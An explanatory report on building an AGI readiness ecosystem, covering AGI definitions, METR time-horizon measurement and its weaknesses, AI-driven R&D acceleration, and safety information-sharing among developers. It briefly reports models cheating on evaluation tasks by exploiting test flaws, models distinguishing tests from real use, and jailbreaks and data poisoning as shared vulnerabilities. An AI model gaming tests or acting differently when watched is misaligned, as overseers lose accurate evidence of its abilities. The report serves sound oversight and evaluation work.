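# Building an ecosystem for AGI readiness

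## What an AGI readiness ecosystem is and who belongs to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. AGI readiness means that someone can measure how close such systems are, that safeguards match their abilities, and that companies and governments have decided in advance how to respond to warnings. An AGI readiness ecosystem is the set of companies, evaluators, researchers and public bodies that prepare for AGI, together with the channels and rules that connect them. No member could do this alone, mostly because members differ in what evidence they hold and in how much they lose by being cautious.

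### Where the phrase comes from

The definition of AGI above is Google DeepMind's. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, an April post on the company's website, that such AI could arrive within the coming years. Their closing section, "Building an ecosystem for AGI readiness", begins with the company's own AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The council analyses AGI risk, recommends safety measures and works with another internal group that reviews projects against the company's AI principles.

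Two outside non-profit research organisations, Apollo and Redwood Research, advised on the part of DeepMind's safety policy that deals with misalignment, where an AI system pursues a goal other than the one people intended. DeepMind also develops best practices with other companies through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and works with government AI institutes on safety testing. Dragan and colleagues hope to contribute to an international consensus on safety, and announce a course on AGI safety for students, researchers and professionals.

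This is one company's account of its own activities, which fall well short of a working system. Readers cannot learn from it what the institutes tested, or whether Apollo and Redwood were free to publish a disagreement. Dragan and colleagues do not discuss how companies should report incidents, or what developers would do together if one of them built something dangerous.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage left his post as OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He treated whether companies and governments were on track to be ready in time as a separate question, which he left open. This was one insider's judgement, and he published no evidence for it, but his job had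 been to advise OpenAI's executives and board on this question.

Brundage distinguished a company's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating companies. He thought he could do more about the world's readiness from outside a company. He used "ready for AGI" to mean roughly "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". This definition is more useful in practice because it does not require anyone to recognise when AGI arrives.

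### Whether AGI is too vague to prepare for

Recognising that day would be hard because definitions of AGI differ. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could work almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. DeepMind's researchers use more than one standard. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the technical paper behind the April post, plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is much stricter than "at least as capable as humans".

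Because people use so many different standards, they reach opposite conclusions about the same systems. In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), wrote that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that they had redefined AGI to reach that conclusion. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and researchers objected (Free Press Journal, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). It was Huang's second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

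*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the concepts of intelligence and generality are disputed, and that the field should pursue several specific goals instead of AGI. This argument is about research goals, but it also applies to preparation, because a government can hardly plan for an event that nobody can identify.

A plan can name particular abilities instead of using the word "AGI". Shah and colleagues describe a process in which a developer first works out which abilities would let somebody cause severe harm, then picks a measurable test score that stands for each, and prepares safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach that score. Companies have already done something similar without first having to decide whether their models were AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several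 companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The reply mostly works, but a list of abilities covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and a test score is useful only if it reflects the model's actual ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

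### The basic vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and excludes those that only build products on another company's model.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Burnell and colleagues observe that evaluators used to test mainly a particular checkpoint, whereas people now use whole systems that combine a model with instructions, tools and sometimes other AI models. The same checkpoint can do much more with good tools than without them, so a reassuring test result may not hold for the finished product.

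Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public can use it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might deploy a dangerous system only internally. Outsiders who test the public products would then learn nothing about it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will take a specific action. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking such thresholds to safeguards, such as restricting access to a model that reaches a given threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these practices were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

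An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an outside check of a company's practices against a stated claim or standard, and it ends in a conclusion. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot break into a bank's network. An evaluator has the model attack a replica of such a network and records how far it gets. An auditor asks whether the developer ran its own test on the version its staff use, whether it left out the bad runs, and whether the safeguards it promised exist. The auditor is checking a safety claim, which is a specific statement by a developer that evidence could confirm or refute.

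### Why readiness needs several parties

Developers hold most of the evidence: training records, internal test results and the unreleased models themselves. They are also poorly placed to judge it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outside evaluators have the skill and fewer reasons to look away, but most of them work from public information and public products. When a developer does let them see more, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence what they examine and what they publish. (Several of these authors work for organisations that test AI systems, and would gain from more auditing. Their description of the access problem is still hard to dispute.)

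Outside testing has already been useful. Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers addressed before release.

Governments can compel people to act, but they often lack evidence and the staff to interpret it. The policy research organisation RAND ran 26 crisis games between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and AI experts spent about two hours responding to an imagined AGI emergency. The resulting report, *Infinite Potential*, recommends that governments learn to evaluate frontier AI independently and stop relying on what developers report about themselves. Games like these let experienced people identify what is missing in an invented crisis, but they cannot show how a real government would cope.

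Researchers and governments also depend on each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the common view that policymakers need scientists' help to manage AI risks, and adds that policymakers can help in return by getting frontier developers to report more. Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

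Better information would not be enough, because competition puts a developer at a disadvantage if it is careful when others are not. In his 2024 post, Brundage explained that each company assumes the others will cut corners to gain an advantage, and cannot check whether they do. Even a sincere promise from a competitor gives little assurance, since the competitor may change its mind later. Brundage and colleagues add that a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and its customers cannot tell the difference. Shah and colleagues fear a "race to the bottom" on safety for similar reasons. They set aside harms that arise among many parties and that no single developer could prevent by changing its own system, because these often require new norms or institutions.

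This argument is about how cautious a company can be on its own. Brundage grants that commercial incentives favour safety in some ways, and companies do sometimes act alone. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, as Hindustan Times reported in *'Extinction in few years'*. A delay of some weeks is compatible with the argument, but a year's delay would be much harder to explain.

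The table sets out the main actors by what they bring and what they have to get from others.

| Actor | What it knows | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Training records, internal test results, unreleased models | Change a model, delay it or restrict access | Credibility as judges of their own work; sight of competitors' practices |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Test methods; common faults across companies | Find what a company missed; confirm or refute its claims | Guaranteed access; enough income from sources other than the companies they check |
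| Academic and non-profit researchers | How models behave and why they fail | Invent better tests and safeguards; publish openly | Detailed reporting from developers |
| Government testing institutes | Results of their own tests on several developers' models | Test before release; advise ministers | In most cases, power to demand access or stop a release |
| Legislators and regulators | The law and the public's complaints | Impose duties and penalties | Technical staff; timely evidence |
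| Industry associations | What their members choose to share | Spread good practice among competitors | Authority over members; independence from them |
| Business customers, investors and insurers | How AI performs in their own business | Refuse to buy, fund or insure | A reliable way to tell careful developers from careless ones |
| International scientific panels | Published research from many countries | Give governments a common account of the evidence | Power to make anyone act on it |

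Most of the world's people belong to none of these groups. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, and lists their absence from the discussion as one of its limitations.

### The tasks, and how to tell whether anyone is doing them

Preparing for AGI consists of six tasks. Each has a test that an outsider could use to check whether anyone is doing it, because promises are a poor guide.

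1. Track how fast AI is advancing. The test is whether a body independent of the developers publishes regular measurements that cover models in internal deployment as well as those on sale.
2. Share safety information between companies. When one developer discovers a dangerous flaw, its competitors should be able to point to a dated warning and to something they changed because of it.
3. Report incidents, meaning cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm, or escaped its limits. Look at who told the authorities: the developer, within a fixed deadline, or a victim or journalist.
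4. Let outsiders check safety practices. Somebody with access to internal records, such as an embedded evaluator who works inside the company for weeks or months, should have published a conclusion about a specific safety claim without the developer having a veto over it.
5. Fix who is obliged to do what. Here the test is whether a developer that breaks a safety commitment faces a penalty from a body it does not control, and cannot escape the penalty by rewriting its own policy.
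6. Agree in advance how to respond. There should be a document, signed by more than one developer before the emergency, that states which measurement triggers action, what the action is and who decides.

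## Tracking how fast AI is advancing

By late 2026, outside evaluators regularly tested the models that anyone could buy, and a few developers published figures about their internal models and research. Shared monitoring would combine these test results and figures through a five-step procedure, so that a government could compare companies with each other and each quarter with the last.

1. Choose a few indicators and define them before anyone sees the results. At least one should measure ability on set tasks, and at least one should measure how much of a developer's own research AI now does.
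2. Measure them the same way at every company, with the same tasks, tools and spending limits, and the same rule for runs in which the model cheats.
3. Include unreleased models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. Measurements of public products therefore lag behind.
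4. Publish the uncertainty along with the number, including how far the number moves under other reasonable methods of analysis.
5. Tie readings to thresholds in advance, and state whether the middle of an estimate or its upper end counts as crossing.

Nobody did all five in 2026. The non-profit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) probably came closest, so its best-known measure is a good place to start.

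### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. The paper found that the best models of the time had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

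METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the calculation starts with how long each task takes people. METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

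Next, the model attempts every task six times, inside a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the successes and failures against the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

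If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These figures are close to the estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours. The 80% horizon is the more useful figure for anyone who needs reliable work.

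A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the figure does not mean that a model can work unattended for 16 hours. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do with little background knowledge, so the figure also does not mean that the model can do two days of an experienced employee's job. The tasks are also tidy, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that models do worse on messier work.

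### From a reading to a date

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR's estimate of its 50% horizon, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours, roughly a working month, would take log2(160/12), or about 3.7, doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives how long that would take.

The main difficulty is that estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's January 2026 figures were 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, while several later estimates were around four months. The starting point is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The table shows the wait in months from February 2026 for each combination of doubling time and starting point.

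| Doubling time | If the true horizon was 5.3 hours | If it was 12 hours | If it was 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 14 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 months | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 196 days | 32 | 24 | 8 |

With the 12-hour estimate, the projected date falls between January 2027 and February 2028, depending on which trend is used. Including the uncertainty about the starting point widens the range to between June 2026 and autumn 2028. The earliest date has already passed, but METR's tests at the time could not have shown whether any model had reached the threshold, because METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

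Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing the Opus 4.6 result a few weeks later, she called her forecasts "much too conservative", though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point. That is sensible, but the slope depends on which years one includes.

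### How the measurement fails

METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). A model that completes nearly all of the tasks fails too few to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The suite can then provide a lower bound on the model's ability but no useful upper bound. Lee (2026) makes this point in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and quotes METR staff calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

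The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks, but they are expensive. Timing three people on each of thirty 160-hour tasks would take 14,400 hours of skilled work, or about eight years for one person. Some of those attempts would fail, and METR excludes failed attempts from its averages.

Small choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the top of the scale. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. METR had already enlarged the suite in January, which cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

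The human times are also unreliable. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them and objects that models may have seen some of the tasks in training. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. The trend would change if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

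Some doublings of AI's time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits one straight line through the whole period may be partly projecting the pace of that easier stretch into the future.

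Estimates vary most when models cheat. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is obviously right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task without cheating. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

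The software around a model can matter almost as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. A program called a harness passes the puzzles to the model and sends its moves back. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with a standard harness and, on the same day, at 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the session. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies. A government worried about what somebody could do with the model should care more about the higher score, because a determined user will also build good tools. A monitoring body should publish both scores and label each with the harness used.

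Methods for measuring AI progress can contain errors or become less useful over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found errors affecting 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and issued a corrected version in June 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved so much of the hardest tier that Epoch declared it saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. METR (2026) reported in February that its trials of how much AI speeds up software developers had become unreliable.

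METR published its latest time horizon update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The "time horizon of AI" therefore increasingly describes performance on tasks that a computer can mark.

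### What the Epoch Capabilities Index does differently

Epoch's own measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), is based on scores from many benchmarks and does not depend on timing people. Epoch fits a single statistical model to all the scores, giving each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can compare a model that took only hard tests with one that took only easy ones. The index remains useful after models saturate any one benchmark, as long as people keep making harder ones.

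ECI's drawback is that a point has no everyday meaning. Naam describes a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has measured, that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 would then imply 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That is close to the four-month doubling time but doesn't independently confirm it, because the conversion is based on METR's measurements.

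Epoch AI also found strong evidence that progress from 2023 onward had accelerated, rather than followed a straight line, on three of the four measures it examined, including the ECI and METR's horizon. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. A new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing any of the research.

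### Measuring the AI research that AI does

Tracking whether AI has started to speed up its own development requires separate indicators. If it has, extrapolating from past trends would underestimate future progress, and companies and governments would have less time to respond.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and other companies may define "leading" differently. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI defined its own measure and judged the result itself.

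*Research acceleration*, a November update from OpenAI, estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

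Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that on real tasks inside the companies, AI reaches 80% success only on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap is expected, since an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Naam's more important claim is that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecasters assumed.

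A rough calculation suggests why people can disagree about OpenAI's numbers. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the two length bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon from the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16. If these estimates are right, the agents got much better at sometimes finishing long jobs but hardly any better at reliably finishing short ones. However, two bands are very little to fit a curve to, and the 80% figures lie well outside them.

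The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also cites OpenAI as saying that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The success rate would understate progress if staff now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned what agents are good at. OpenAI's specialists also said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people.

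Until November, every series of this kind was a company's report on itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first from outside. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

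The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, and scores from public models alone could still reflect a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

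METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but it worked from Anthropic's data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

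The causes are harder still to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole is moving perhaps twice as fast, so either those estimates are inflated or most of the time saved goes into work that does not limit progress.

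Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion as METR's judgement tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's operations. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Overall, the evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, the evidence that AI was the main cause is weaker, and the evidence that AI caused an industry-wide acceleration is weaker still.

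### Tying readings to thresholds

These distinctions matter because companies have attached commitments to them. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but estimated the speed-up at less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report gave this estimate with less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

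If the trigger is a doubling of the pace, METR's central estimate of 1.9 falls just short, the top of its interval is well past it, and the 1.4 for all developers is well below it. Anyone who chooses among these figures after seeing them can decide whether the trigger has been met. A usable threshold therefore has to be defined in advance by the measure, the comparison period and the part of the interval that counts. For severe risks there is a good case for using the upper end, since a late warning may be useless, but a very noisy measure would then cause constant false alarms.

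OpenAI uses its own scale. In a safety document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether OpenAI's models are ahead of or behind Anthropic's in self-improvement.

### What a common monitoring body would need

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a combined assessment of AI progress. In it, Bengio and colleagues bring together published research for governments, presenting capability trends alongside reasons to doubt the tests. The report can give a minister a sense of what most specialists accept, which no company's chart provides.

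However, pooling does not create new measurements. Fox notes that METR's chart is one of the report's key references, so agreement between the two is little extra evidence. The report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out at the start of February. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February, corrected its recent readings in March, and by May had a model that reached the limit of its scale. Governments would need something closer to a quarterly bulletin.

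A body that tracks how fast AI is advancing would need access to unreleased models on the same terms at every large developer. This is feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they took part voluntarily. The body would also need a secret set of long tasks and the money to replace them once models can complete them. METR says it has limited capacity and cannot promise to cover every notable model.

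*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much companies automate in practice, and cannot show whether safety work is keeping up. It proposes collecting, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or oversight. OpenAI already publishes similar figures. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and the documented time its staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. Outsiders could compare developers if they all reported the same items with the same definitions.

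OpenAI says that the law should require AI companies to track and report such indicators. The hard part will be confidentiality. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That risk is real, but citing it also helps a company protect its trade secrets. A monitoring body could publish the rate of progress and its uncertainty while keeping the company's methods private, provided that it could see those methods and the company could not edit the published rate.

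## Sharing safety information between AI companies

When an AI company finds a way around safeguards that a competitor also uses, it is usually the only one that can warn the competitor. Whether it does depends largely on how much it would lose by doing so. A monitoring body could tell governments how capable AI models have become, but it would do little to help the competitor in this situation.

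### What companies could tell each other

The table lists six kinds of information, roughly in order of how much a company loses by disclosing them, from least to most. A jailbreak, in the second row, is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards.

| Information | Who gains | What the sender loses | What usually blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and attackers, such as accounts used for an attack | Every company the same attacker might target | Very little | Customer privacy |
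| Vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak | Companies with similar models, and their users | Some reputation; control over who knows before a fix exists | Fear of leaks and liability |
| Safety methods | Competitors that would otherwise have to invent them | A research lead, especially if the method also makes models more useful | Trade secrecy; slow internal review |
| Dangerous capabilities found in testing | Competitors a few months behind, and governments | Secrecy about how good an unreleased model is | Commercial secrecy; competition law |
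| Safeguards that failed | Companies relying on the same safeguard | Protection from regulators, customers and people who might sue | The company's own lawyers |
| Training details | Mostly competitors, for commercial reasons | Its most valuable secrets | Almost everyone in the company |

A company that warns others about a safety flaw bears most of the burden, while the others get most of the benefit. Suppose that six companies each find one serious flaw a year, and that a company loses 20 units by warning the others and gains 10 from each warning it receives. If all six share, each gains 50 and loses 20, for a net gain of 30. But a company that stays silent while the others share keeps the full 50, and silence leaves it 20 units better off whatever the others do. If all six therefore stay silent, each gives up the net gain of 30.

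Companies could change this by cutting off members that never contribute, or by making it easier to send a warning, for example through a private channel. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, suggests that a developer's lawyers and press officers might let it share research with other developers even if they would not let it publish that research.

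### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs the best-developed private channel. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and every Chinese developer.

All the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

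- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data a model learns from
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to develop biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

At that stage only member firms could receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) adds that recipients may use it for only nine purposes, including evaluations, safeguards, incident response and safety research. They may also train models on it if the aim is to close a known safety gap. That condition would be hard to enforce, since nobody outside the company can easily tell what a set of training examples was for.

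The three categories exclude most of the table's lower rows. Training methods and release plans fit none of them. A company could argue either way about whether they cover an internal safeguard that failed without an attack. The agreement is not public, so the categories' exact boundaries are unknown, and *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not establish how the agreement would be enforced, if at all.

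The Frontier Model Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams who work on a particular risk and spares them irrelevant material. It also explains that firms hold back information because they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits and losing ground to competitors. It therefore recommends that sharing a finding should not automatically trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. This is reasonable for early warnings and minor faults, but it could let a company disclose a serious failure only to its competitors, in confidence.

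There is some evidence that members use the channel. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It adds that they had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. But the update gives no counts, dates or examples of a warning that led a named company to change something, so it falls short of the test proposed earlier.

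The most specific reported use of information sharing concerns distillation, a way of copying an AI model by prompting it for outputs that can then be used to train another (Toner, 2026). In testimony to the Senate, Toner described a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such interactions. That averages about 670 per account, which may not look unusual to somebody watching a single account. Companies that share what they observe have a better chance of spotting the pattern.

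In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Bloomberg attributed this to people familiar with the matter, and the Forum's May brief does not mention distillation. If the report is right, fierce competitors can share operational information through the Forum. It is weak evidence that they would share anything embarrassing, because all three had a commercial reason to cooperate and those who lost out were outsiders. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reported that US authorities put the cost of this copying to American developers at billions of dollars a year.

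The Forum planned to pilot sharing with other frontier developers. In November, some of these developers signed a separate declaration in which ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, promised to provide early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

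### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Companies can also learn from each other by testing each other's models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each company used the other's API, the interface programmers use to access a model, and each relaxed some external safety filters so that the tests could run. They exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

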